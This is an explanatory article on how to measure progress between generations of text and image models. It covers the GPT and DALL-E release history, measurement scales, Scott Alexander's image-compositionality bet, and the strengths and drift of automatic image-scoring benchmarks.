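# How fast is generative AI improving? Comparing generations of text and image models

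## What a model generation is, and what measuring pace requires

Generative AI models produce text, images or other media in response to a request, usually written in ordinary language. Developers release them in series, and people mostly judge how fast the technology is improving by comparing one model in a series with the next, such as the image generator DALL-E 2 with DALL-E 3, or the text model GPT-4 with GPT-5. All four come from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. What people can learn from such a comparison depends on which releases they compare, which test they use, and what kind of scale the test is scored on.

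### What text and image models do

A text model continues text. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑4*, explains that the company trained the base model to predict the next word in a document, using web-scale text that included right and wrong solutions to math problems. Developers call this stage pretraining. A base model may answer a question in ways far from what the user wanted, so OpenAI then fine-tuned it with human feedback. In this stage, people judge answers, and further training moves the model toward the kind they prefer. Most of GPT-4's ability seemed to come from pretraining. The feedback stage did not raise its exam scores, and it lowered them unless deliberate effort was made to prevent this.

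Reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released in September 2024, go through a further stage of training. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to teach the model to work through a problem at length before answering.

The first DALL-E applied next-word prediction to pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) describes a 12-billion-parameter version of the company's text model GPT-3, trained on pairs of captions and images. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. Software compressed each image into a grid of 32 by 32 codes. The model learned to predict a sequence of up to 256 units of caption text followed by the 1,024 image codes, one item at a time. Given only a caption, it could then predict a picture. Later image models work differently internally, but they also generate pictures from captions.

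Many different images can fit the same caption, so there is no single correct image to compare against. People can still check whether an image contains what the caption asked for. OpenAI's example was a hedgehog in a red hat, yellow gloves, blue shirt and green pants, where the model must draw every garment in the right color. The first DALL-E tended to mix up the colors as the number of objects grew, and rewording a caption without changing its meaning could make the model fail where it had succeeded.

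### Generations and their dates

A generation is a model release that people treat as the successor of an earlier one. The developer decides which releases get a new number, and no technical standard governs the choice. OpenAI has emphasized different things each time. *Language models are few-shot learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) set GPT-3 apart by its size, 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type. For GPT-4, the company emphasized a rebuilt training system, which it had tested by training GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 system card*, the safety and testing document for that release, describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them for each request. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6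 Astra debuts* (2026).

| Line | Release | Date | Months since the entry above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | |
| | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 34 |
| | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 29 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 13 |
| Image | DALL-E | 5 January 2021 | |
| | DALL-E 2 | 6 April 2022 | 15 |
| | DALL-E 3 | 19 October 2023, in ChatGPT (unveiled in September) | 18 |
| | GPT-4o image generation | 25 March 2025 (first shown in May 2024) | 17 |
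| | ChatGPT Images 2.5 | 8 September 2026 | 17 |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own posts, including *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) and *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). The GPT-4 date is that of the blog post in which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the announcement. Fortune (2022) reported the DALL-E 2 announcement on 6 April. This is consistent with *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, in which Jang (2022), an OpenAI employee, wrote in May that the preview had begun the month before. The DALL-E 3 dates come from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI integrates its latest image generator DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT app* (2023).

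### Why a version number is no unit of progress

The gaps in the text column depend on when OpenAI chose to use a whole number, so their shrinking from 34 months to 13 doesn't by itself show that progress sped up sharply. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4o and a series of reasoning models such as o3. It did not call any of them GPT-5, although its *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025) presented GPT-5 as uniting and exceeding their advances. GPT-6 came about a year after GPT-5 but only about two months after the last update, GPT-5.6, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra* pointed out.

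The image column also looks evenly spaced only because the table leaves out two releases. OpenAI released GPT-Image-1.5 in December 2025, according to Heise's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*, and ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026). With both included, the gaps between releases since March 2025 are about nine, four and five months.

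Some of the largest changes, such as reasoning models, came without a new version number. In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL-E with GPT-4o's built-in image generation as the default in ChatGPT, and there was no DALL-E 4. A model with a new number may also show no gain at first. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, Willison (2026) quoted the testing company Artificial Analysis, which had scored it at 61 on its index of intelligence tests, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the new model 6 points ahead, so a comparison of the two models showed either no gain or a clear one depending on the date.

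A model's predecessor is not always obvious, either. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 pairs six older models with six new ones, including GPT-4o with the fast model and o3 with the reasoning model. Comparing GPT-5 with the GPT-4 of March 2023 covers 29 months of work, while comparing its reasoning model with o3 covers only a few. A single name can also refer to different systems over time. When GPT-4 launched, OpenAI told developers that it would automatically update the model behind the name "gpt-4", and that those who wanted the original should request "gpt-4-0314". The GPT-5 router keeps learning from users' behavior after release, and a smaller model takes over once a user reaches the usage limit.

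A further difficulty is that one release may change several things at once. DALL-E 3 is the clearest case. In *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it had built a system to write better descriptions of its training images and had trained the new model on them. The product changed too, because ChatGPT now expanded a user's short idea into a detailed prompt and let the user ask for revisions in conversation. OpenAI maintained in *DALL·E 3*, its page on the model, that the images were better "even when given the same prompt", so the new model probably accounts for part of the improvement. Someone who tried both products saw the combined effect of these changes. The effects of changes in later image releases are just as hard to separate. Images 2.0 added a mode that searches the web and plans a layout before drawing, as eWeek reported, and Images 2.5 arrived with a sketching tool and templates.

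For text models, the measured improvement between generations can also depend on which stage of training is compared. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model can tell facts from plausible falsehoods, OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the version further trained with human feedback was much better.

### Which is better, how much better, and is it speeding up?

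People who argue about the pace of AI often conflate three questions: which of two models is better, how much better it is, and whether models are improving faster than before. Evidence that settles one may not help answer the others.

OpenAI reported in *DALL·E 2* that evaluators preferred DALL-E 2 to the original DALL-E 71.7% of the time for matching the caption and 88.8% of the time for photorealism. These percentages show that the newer model was better on both counts, but not how much better. If every image from the older model had one small but visible flaw, evaluators could choose the newer model nearly every time even if the improvement was slight.

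Measuring pace requires more than an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. Suppose a diary describes three successive days as cool, warm and hot. It shows that each day was warmer than the last, but not whether the second rise was larger than the first. Numbering the days 1, 2 and 3 makes the warming look steady, while numbering them 1, 5 and 6 makes it appear to slow. Both sets of numbers fit the order, and the diary gives no reason to prefer either.

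On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts. Degrees Celsius form such a scale. If a thermometer showed 10, 20 and 35 degrees on those three days, the rises were 10 and 15 degrees, and the warming sped up. Switching to Fahrenheit does not alter this: the readings become 50, 68 and 95, the rises 18 and 27, and the second is still one and a half times the first. (Statements such as "twice as good" demand still more, a true zero. 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C, as the Fahrenheit figures make plain.)

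The general rule is short. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be a measure's values at three equally spaced dates. Progress on that measure sped up if

(*x*₃ − *x*₂) − (*x*₂ − *x*₁) > 0.

Progress is accelerating if the later of two successive gains is larger than the earlier one, with each gain divided by the time it took if the spacing is unequal. On an interval scale, scores can be relabeled only by replacing *x* with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive. This multiplies the difference between the two gains by *a*, so its sign stays the same. On an ordinal scale, any relabeling that keeps the order is allowed, and some of these reverse the sign. An ordinal scale is therefore enough to establish which model is better, but not how much better. That requires an interval scale, and a claim of acceleration requires both an interval scale and dates. If, as one argument runs, AI capability as such has no interval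 scale, then "AI progress is accelerating" is always a statement about some chosen measure.

Equal gains on a measure often don't represent equal improvements. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Percentiles rank a model against people, and more people score near the middle than at the extremes, so the same gain in marks raises a model's percentile more in the middle. If marks follow a bell curve, going from the 89th percentile to the 99th takes more than four times as many extra marks as going from the 50th to the 60th. The bar exam result is good evidence that GPT-4 was better at the exam than GPT-3.5. But a comparison between that improvement and the next one should use marks instead of percentiles, and even then it has to assume that a mark is worth the same everywhere on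 the exam.

### What a measure of pace needs

Comparing two generations requires giving both the same test, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The well-known MMLU benchmark, for example, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The number of attempts also matters. For the examples in its 2021 post, OpenAI had the first DALL-E produce 512 images per caption and showed the 32 that another model ranked highest. Its 2025 post on GPT-4o's images labeled many pictures "Best of 8" and some "Best of 1". Comparing the images in these posts therefore compares selection procedures as well as models. Training on the test questions can also distort scores. A minority of the problems in GPT-4's exams appeared in its training data, although OpenAI believed the results were representative.

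The test must also be neither too easy nor too hard for the models being compared. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could be subtle in casual conversation, which both models handle well, and that it emerged only when tasks became complex enough. An example of a test that is too hard for early models is a 2025 demonstration that asked for a grid of sixteen specified objects, from a blue star to a rainbow-colored lightning bolt. The first DALL-E, which struggled with far fewer objects, and a much worse model would presumably both have failed nearly every such prompt, so the test could not have distinguished them. The problem with text benchmarks now is mostly saturation, meaning that models score close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, so the next model can gain at most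 two points there, however much better it is.

Finally, measuring a trend requires enough dated points. Four whole-numbered GPT models give three steps, and three steps allow only two comparisons of speed, so one unusual release can decide the result. Researchers get more points by including intermediate models and those of other developers, and they often track the frontier, the best models available at a given date. One company's series can be a poor guide to the frontier. Platformer's *How to see the future using DALL-E 3* noted that the rival generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion kept improving after 2022 while DALL-E did not. In OpenAI's series, the progress of those months appears as a single jump in autumn 2023, although much of it had already happened in rival models. GPT-6 Astra is a similar case, at least on the Artificial Analysis index, where the higher of its two early scores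 only matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

The measured pace depends on whether models are dated by first showing or by release. OpenAI showed GPT-4o's image output in May 2024 but took more than ten months to release it, as Willison (2025) noted in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*. DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o's image output are eight months apart by first showing and seventeen by release in ChatGPT, so using release dates makes the same improvement appear about half as fast.

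## Bets on fixed prompts: image models from DALL-E 2 to GPT-4o

A simple way to compare successive generations of models is to try the same few prompts on each one. The best-known example is a $100 bet in June 2022 between Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and a reader known as Vitor. Over the next three years, people ran its five prompts through image models from DALL-E 2 to GPT-4o.

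### What the two sides disagreed about

DALL-E 2 was new in June 2022 and produced impressive images, but it often got the relations in a prompt wrong, such as which object has which property and what is where. Researchers call the ability to get these relations right compositionality. Surge AI, a company whose workers rate the output of AI models, asked DALL-E 2 for a red cat sitting on a blue dog, with a black pig flying overhead. None of the images had a blue dog or a flying pig, and only one of the cats was red. Surge compared the model to a "bag-of-words" system, which registers the words in a sentence but not their order.

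Alexander had guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of these errors, perhaps within months. Vitor thought the errors were more fundamental because DALL-E 2 had no internal model of the world. To him the problem looked "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building an AI with general human abilities.

In *My Bet*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained why he took the bet. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, had published a list of simple questions that the text model GPT-2 got wrong. Alexander tried nine of them on an advanced version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked the answers. He expected image models to improve in the same way, and thought a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" would solve DALL-E 2's problems.

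This reflected a disagreement about what understanding is. Alexander holds that understanding consists of matching deeper patterns, and that no sharp line separates it from pattern-matching. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. He argued that young children use the same mental processes as adults, only less well. If that is also true of AI models, larger models and ordinary engineering should keep improving compositionality. Vitor's view implied that models would keep failing until someone found a different approach.

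They agreed on five prompts, each with a style and a scene:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, a raven on her shoulder, and a key in the raven's mouth.
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat.
3. Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick.
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

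On June 1, 2025, Alexander would pick the best image model available, and it would produce ten images for each prompt. He would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

### Three years of results

Most of the history comes from Alexander's final account, Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

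| Tested | Model | Prompts passed (of 5) | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen (Google) | 3 | Alexander |
| | | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 (Google) | 3 | Alexander |
| | | 4 | a user who ran the prompts |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won |

In September 2022, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google had not released Imagen, but an employee ran the prompts for him. The model would not generate people, so the prompts used robots instead. Alexander judged that Imagen got the cat, llama and basketball prompts right, accepting a robot in a little hat as a farmer. By his count, another Google model, Parti, got two prompts right, and a third in its eleventh image, one past the limit of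 ten.

Surge AI then had ten of its workers grade Imagen's pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the best llama picture, because some thought the object on the llama's rear was a globe or weren't sure it was attached to the animal. Nobody saw a farmer or thought the robot was inside a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. Surge also showed workers the images without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. This was a useful check, because people who know what an image is meant to show are more likely to see it. None of the guesses Surge published included lipstick, a cathedral or a bell on a tail. Alexander withdrew his claim.

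In another of Surge's tests, 20 workers compared Imagen's images with DALL-E's without knowing which was which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E on two, a much narrower gap than Alexander's count of 3 to 0.

For the January 2024 test, Surge AI generated ten images per prompt with DALL-E 3 and ten with Midjourney, and had five workers rate each one. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine of its ten images, the farmer in two, and the other three prompts in none. All 50 of Midjourney's images failed. Midjourney had kept improving between the releases of DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, so a model can evidently get better at making attractive pictures without getting much better at following prompts.

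DALL-E 3 nearly passed a third prompt, which asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. In one image the fox wore lipstick but seemed to float beside the astronaut. In another the astronaut held the fox, but the red at its mouth might not have been lipstick. Surge showed both images to workers who did not know the prompt. They described the first fox as floating and thought the red in the second image was a tongue or a cherry.

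That verdict mattered to many forecasters, who had been predicting whether Edwin Chen, who runs Surge, would judge a model to have won the bet in 2023. The combined forecast of 85 people on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90% for yes. Alexander puts the figure at 62% for prediction markets, where traders were outraged by the verdict and insulted Chen. The forecasts depended on how strict Chen would be as well as how good the models would be, so a trader could be right about the models and still lose.

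Imagen 3 was the first model to reach the winning score without a ruling against it, but no independent grader reviewed its images. A user who had at most four images per prompt to choose from counted four passes and failed only the raven. Alexander also failed the fox, because he saw no lipstick.

GPT-4o removed most of the doubt on June 1, 2025, when it got all five prompts right on the first try. The only debatable detail was again the color of the ball, which Gwern was willing to call red because the whole picture had a yellow tint and people allow for the light when they judge a color. Without that prompt, Alexander would still have had four. Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms and announced results without consulting him. Alexander agreed and apologized in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*.

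By Surge's standard, Alexander's first guess of a few months was much too optimistic, but the three-year deadline was long enough. The result is weaker evidence about why the models improved. DALL-E 3 differed from DALL-E 2 in more than size, because OpenAI also trained it on better descriptions of its images, and GPT-4o produces images within a model that also handles text. Alexander's explanation, scale plus normal progress, holds up if these changes count as normal progress, but someone on Vitor's side could call them the new approach that was needed.

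### How the pass rule can make a gradual gain look like a leap

The rule of three prompts out of five, with ten tries at each, was generous. Suppose that every image has the same chance *p* of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one image in ten is right, so that a prompt passes, is

*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

The chance of winning is the chance that exactly three, four or five prompts pass:

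10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵.

| Chance that one image is right | Chance that a prompt passes | Chance of winning the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

A model that gets 2% of its images right misses with all ten images 0.98¹⁰ = 82% of the time, so it passes a prompt 18% of the time and has about a 5% chance of the three or more passes needed to win the bet. A model that gets 10% right has a 77% chance of winning, though someone who asked each model for a single picture would probably see no difference. If accuracy rose by a point or two with each update, an observer who saw only wins and losses would see years of failure followed by a sudden breakthrough.

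Soon after making the bet, Vitor wrote in a comment under an essay by Marcus that counting only the best sample made the task too easy for the AI. He still thought such bets worthwhile because they let people state their intuitions in a form that events can prove wrong.

Prompts are not equally hard. DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 images right, or 22%. If that rate had applied to every prompt, it would have won the bet more than 99% of the time. It lost because nine of the 11 were pictures of the cat. Chance also played a part. If DALL-E 3's true success rate on the fox was 5%, another ten images would have had a 40% chance of including a correct one. Together with its successes on the cat and the farmer, one correct fox would have been enough to win.

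GPT-4o's result was much stronger than the rule required. At 10% accuracy, the chance of five first-try successes in a row is one in 100,000, and even at 55% accuracy it is only about 5%. So GPT-4o was very probably far more accurate than DALL-E 3 on these prompts, even allowing for the change of judge between the two tests.

The table of results is a poor guide to whether progress sped up. By the stricter count each time, models got one more prompt right in the first three months, one more in the next 16, one more in the next 11 and two more in the last six. The apparent slowdown and later acceleration rest on steps of only one or two prompts, and nothing suggests that getting a bell onto a llama's tail takes as much progress as getting lipstick onto a fox. The table also dates models by when they were tested, rather than when they were first shown. Google had announced Imagen in May 2022,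 before the bet began. OpenAI first showed GPT-4o's images in May 2024, months before anyone tried the prompts on Imagen 3, so dating models by their first showing would put the score of five before the score of three.

### Does winning the bet show that models mastered compositionality?

Marcus never thought the bet could settle the larger question. When Alexander first claimed victory, Marcus objected in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* (2022) that five prompts were far too few, that ten tries at each were too many, and that Alexander had tested several models and reported the best. He preferred Winoground, a benchmark in which a model must match two images with two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as plants surrounding a lightbulb and a lightbulb surrounding plants. The models its creators tested did little better than chance,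 while people scored about 90%.

Marcus compared the bet to tossing a coin five times, which can easily come up heads three times by luck. The comparison is weak because a model with no grasp of the prompt would almost never put lipstick on a fox by accident. Even a few clear successes show that a model can produce such scenes, though not how often it will succeed with other prompts. Alexander largely agreed with this limit, replying that he had claimed only "some evidence" and had said that Imagen had not fully mastered compositionality.

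Alexander's final post, in 2025, opened with a broader description of the bet, as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that passing five prompts amounted to mastery. The prompts had been public for three years, so they might have entered the training data, or developers might have trained models on similar scenes. Marcus then tried new prompts, asking GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, it drew the person with two arms, the bear with two heads and the bicycle with one wheel.

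About two weeks earlier, Marcus had reported in *Image generation* that Google's newer Imagen 4 failed all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut. It also drew watches showing about ten past ten, the usual time in advertisements, whatever time he asked for. Errors like these suggest that part of the difficulty is drawing anything rare in the training images, even when the prompt is simple.

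Alexander answered the point about training data by saying that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of similar difficulty. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, readers discussed one such prompt, a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and a reader who had suspected contamination found the image convincing. Marcus himself reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene with a scientist holding up a blue frisbee that had a red basketball on top. Memorized prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But these checks were informal, and nobody had chosen the new prompts in advance and had an independent judge grade the images.

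Alexander had already published an example of GPT-4o failing a harder prompt. He asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with the headline "I WON MY THREE YEAR AI BET". He also asked for a raven on the fox's shoulder with a key in its mouth. The picture was close but not quite right. Readers pointed out that the raven was perched on a shoulder not properly joined to the fox, and they argued again about whether the ball was red. One reader reported that Flux, an image model released the previous summer, got the same prompt right on the first try, but no one else graded that image.

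Failures on long prompts are hard to interpret because small error rates compound. If a model gets each relation right 90% of the time, independently, it will get a prompt with three relations right 73% of the time and one with eight 43% of the time. Any imperfect model, like any person, will fail if the prompt is long enough. Alexander compared GPT-4o to a person drawing from memory after hearing a description once. He expected the problem to ease when models could plan a picture, draw part of it and check it against the prompt. Marcus predicted that easy counterexamples would still turn up at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models.

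### How current models do

Recent image models draw most elements of a detailed scene correctly. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested models on the 48 descriptions that an AI model rated hardest from a collection of about 7,000 photographs. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 scored 82.3, losing points mainly for wrong counts and distorted shapes. The judge was another Google model, which may have favored Nano Banana Pro. The scoring also gave partial credit, which the bet did not. When the prompt described a car-shaped mailbox, FLUX.2 drew an ordinary mailbox on wheels and still scored 50. The prompts also describe real photographs, so they contain few combinations as odd as a fox in lipstick.

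Image models score much lower when the prompts are strange or exacting and every hard requirement must be met. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests them on 801 such prompts, written with the help of AI, including one for a compass on a boat whose needle points toward the setting sun. Nano Banana Pro did best among the image models, getting 23.9% fully right. GPT-4o's image model, under its developer name GPT-Image-1, got 5.2%. Its successors got 6.0%, 10.2% and 14.9%, the last from GPT-Image-2.5 in September 2026. On prompts that contradict common sense, which are the closest to Alexander's, OpenAI's models rose from 7.0% to 23.0% over the same releases.

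The same study offers some support for Alexander's idea about planning. When the text model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote each prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 drew it, the share of images that were fully right rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. But on prompts about space and perspective, the share fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, so planning in words did not help the model put things in the right place. GPT-6 Astra reached 40.5% overall by writing code that drew the picture, though its results were less attractive than those of the best image models. With a year left on Marcus's prediction, the best models still fail on some prompts, including some, like the compass, that a child could check.

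## Scored tests of image models, and how they age

Five prompts are too few to measure how much one image model improves on the last. Scored tests use hundreds or thousands, and the scorer is usually another AI model because grading so many images by hand is slow and expensive. These tests have measured the improvement from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3, but their results vary widely. Scorers also go out of date, because newer models produce images unlike those the scorers were built to check.

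### How OpenAI compared DALL-E 3 with DALL-E 2

OpenAI described its method and results in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023). The paper starts from the premise that image models learn from pictures paired with poor captions from the web. Most of these captions leave out where things are, how many there are and what color they are, and some have little to do with the picture. One web caption for a photo of a quilt under an iron read "is he finished...just about!"

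To fix this, OpenAI generated new captions by machine. It first trained a captioner, a language model that predicts a caption word by word from a compressed description of the image. It then trained the captioner further on a small set of long captions that covered the background, colors, style and any visible text. For the quilt, the captioner now described the patchwork, the pastel strips and the steam from the iron. OpenAI ran the captioner on every training image and trained DALL-E 3 on 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones. It included the originals to keep DALL-E 3 from picking up quirks of the captioner's style.

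To isolate the effect of captions, Betker and colleagues trained three otherwise identical models, one on the original captions, one on mostly short machine-written captions and one on mostly detailed machine-written captions. Both models trained on machine-written captions did slightly better than the first when the test prompts were original captions, and much better when the prompts were detailed captions. The researchers warn against crediting captions with all of DALL-E 3's gain over DALL-E 2, because DALL-E 3 had many other improvements.

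The comparison used three automatic tests. The first was the CLIP score. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained so that an image and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. If *z*ᵢ is the list for the image and *z*ₜ the list for the prompt, the score is 100 times the cosine of the angle between them:

CLIP score = 100 × (*z*ᵢ · *z*ₜ) / (‖*z*ᵢ‖ ‖*z*ₜ‖).

OpenAI averaged it over 4,096 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs.

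The second test was DrawBench, a set of about 200 tricky prompts. GPT-V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, judged whether each of four images per prompt was correct. OpenAI ran this test twice, once with the original short prompts and once with detailed descriptions that GPT-4 had written from them, since a model trained on long captions works best with long prompts. Both times, GPT-V judged the images against the short prompts. In the third test, T2I-CompBench, a question-answering model checked whether objects had the right colors, shapes and textures.

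People also compared DrawBench images side by side, and OpenAI turned their choices into Elo ratings, a method borrowed from chess.

| Measure | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Gain | Share of the distance to 100% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 31.4 | 32.0 | 0.6 | |
| DrawBench, short prompts | 49.0% | 70.4% | 21.4 | 42% |
| DrawBench, expanded prompts | 52.4% | 81.0% | 28.6 | 60% |
| T2I-CompBench, colors | 59.2% | 81.1% | 21.9 | 54% |
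| T2I-CompBench, shapes | 54.7% | 67.5% | 12.8 | 28% |
| T2I-CompBench, textures | 63.7% | 80.7% | 17.0 | 47% |
| Human choices on DrawBench (Elo) | −79.3 | 61.7 | 141.0 | |

The CLIP score rose by 2%, while the share of correct images on DrawBench with expanded prompts rose by 55%. Neither percentage measures the true size of the improvement. The CLIP gain is easier to judge against the gaps between other models. DALL-E 2's CLIP score was 0.9 points higher than that of a rival, Stable Diffusion XL. That gap is larger than OpenAI's gain over a whole generation, even though the two models were nearly level on DrawBench (49.0% and 46.9%). Human raters preferred Stable Diffusion XL to DALL-E 2, so the CLIP score and GPT-V both ranked these two models in the opposite order from the raters.

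On the usual Elo formula, a lead of 141 points means people would choose DALL-E 3's image over DALL-E 2's about 69% of the time. The win rate also depends on what raters are asked to judge. Against Midjourney 5.2, DALL-E 3's ratings imply that it would win about 82% of comparisons on following the prompt, but only 56% on style and 53% on whether the objects looked plausible.

OpenAI chose these tests and ran them on its own model. It instructed GPT-V not to nitpick, and GPT-V did no better than chance at judging whether an image had the right number of objects, so OpenAI added human raters. The paper also gives no scores for the first DALL-E, so it can't show whether this improvement was larger than the previous one.

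### What the automatic scores measure

The paper doesn't report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which researchers had long used to compare image models. FID compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. A network trained to recognize objects in photographs turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. FID is the squared distance between the average features of the two sets, plus a term for how much the spread of the features differs:

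FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½).

Here μᵣ and μ_g are the averages for the real and generated images. The matrices Σᵣ and Σ_g show how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A lower FID is better. With only one feature, FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and the generated ones average 12 with a standard deviation of 2, FID is 4 + 1 = 5.

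This formula doesn't include the prompt, so FID would stay the same if someone shuffled a model's images and every prompt got the wrong one, though any person would notice. FID also uses only averages and spreads. If half the real images had a feature value of 7 and half had 13, their average would be 10 and their standard deviation 3. A model whose images formed a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation would get a perfect score of zero, even though most of its images resembled neither group.

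The CLIP score takes the prompt into account but reduces the whole match to one number. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) checks each part of the prompt separately, using 553 simple prompts, such as a photo of two objects in two different colors. An object detector, a model that finds and outlines objects, searches the image for the objects the prompt names. Software then counts them and compares the positions of their centers. To check an object's color, it replaces the background with gray and uses CLIP to pick the color word that fits best. An image passes only if every check succeeds.

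Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval and the CLIP score with human judgments of 1,200 images. GenEval matched the human judgments 83% of the time and the CLIP score 80%, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. The overall figures are close partly because the CLIP score did slightly better than GenEval on the easiest tasks, single objects and colors. On counting, it did 22 points worse, even with the most favorable pass mark for each task. Models of CLIP's type also performed near chance on captions containing a negation, according to earlier work cited in *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026).

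GenEval had known errors. It could misjudge the color of an object with holes because the background showed through, and its detector tended to merge overlapping objects of the same kind. It was also less accurate on clip art.

Question-answering scorers are more flexible. They typically use a language model to break the prompt into questions, such as whether there is a dog and whether it is red, and a vision model to answer them. However, *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon et al., 2024) found that several such scorers did not significantly outperform the CLIP score, particularly on difficult errors that image models had actually made.

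The wording of the questions matters too. Elfatairy and colleagues asked eight vision models either whether a bench was wooden or whether it was non-wooden. All eight agreed less with people on the second kind of question, by 1 to 19 points on a 100-point scale that corrects for chance agreement. Hu and colleagues, who created GenOlympiad, made a vision model a more reliable judge by having it first mark the relevant objects and lines on the image, then having a program work out the answer from the marks. This raised its agreement with people on 117 hard questions to 91%, from 68% when it answered directly.

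### Benchmark drift

GenEval's 83% agreement with people applied to images from 2022 and 2023. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it still held, using images that eight models released over about three years generated from all 553 prompts. Three people judged each image. The study repeated this for six of the models with expanded prompts, for a total of 23,226 judgments. The table shows five of the models with the original prompts.

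| Model | Passed by GenEval's scorer | Passed by people | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7 |
| Qwen-Image (Alibaba) | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Google) | 75.4% | 93.1% | 18 |

Kamath and colleagues call this widening gap benchmark drift. The images had changed while the prompts and the scorer stayed the same. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO photographs, which usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. It recognized such a table in a Stable Diffusion 2.1 image. When a 2025 model drew a good dining table differently, the detector labeled it a bench and the image failed.

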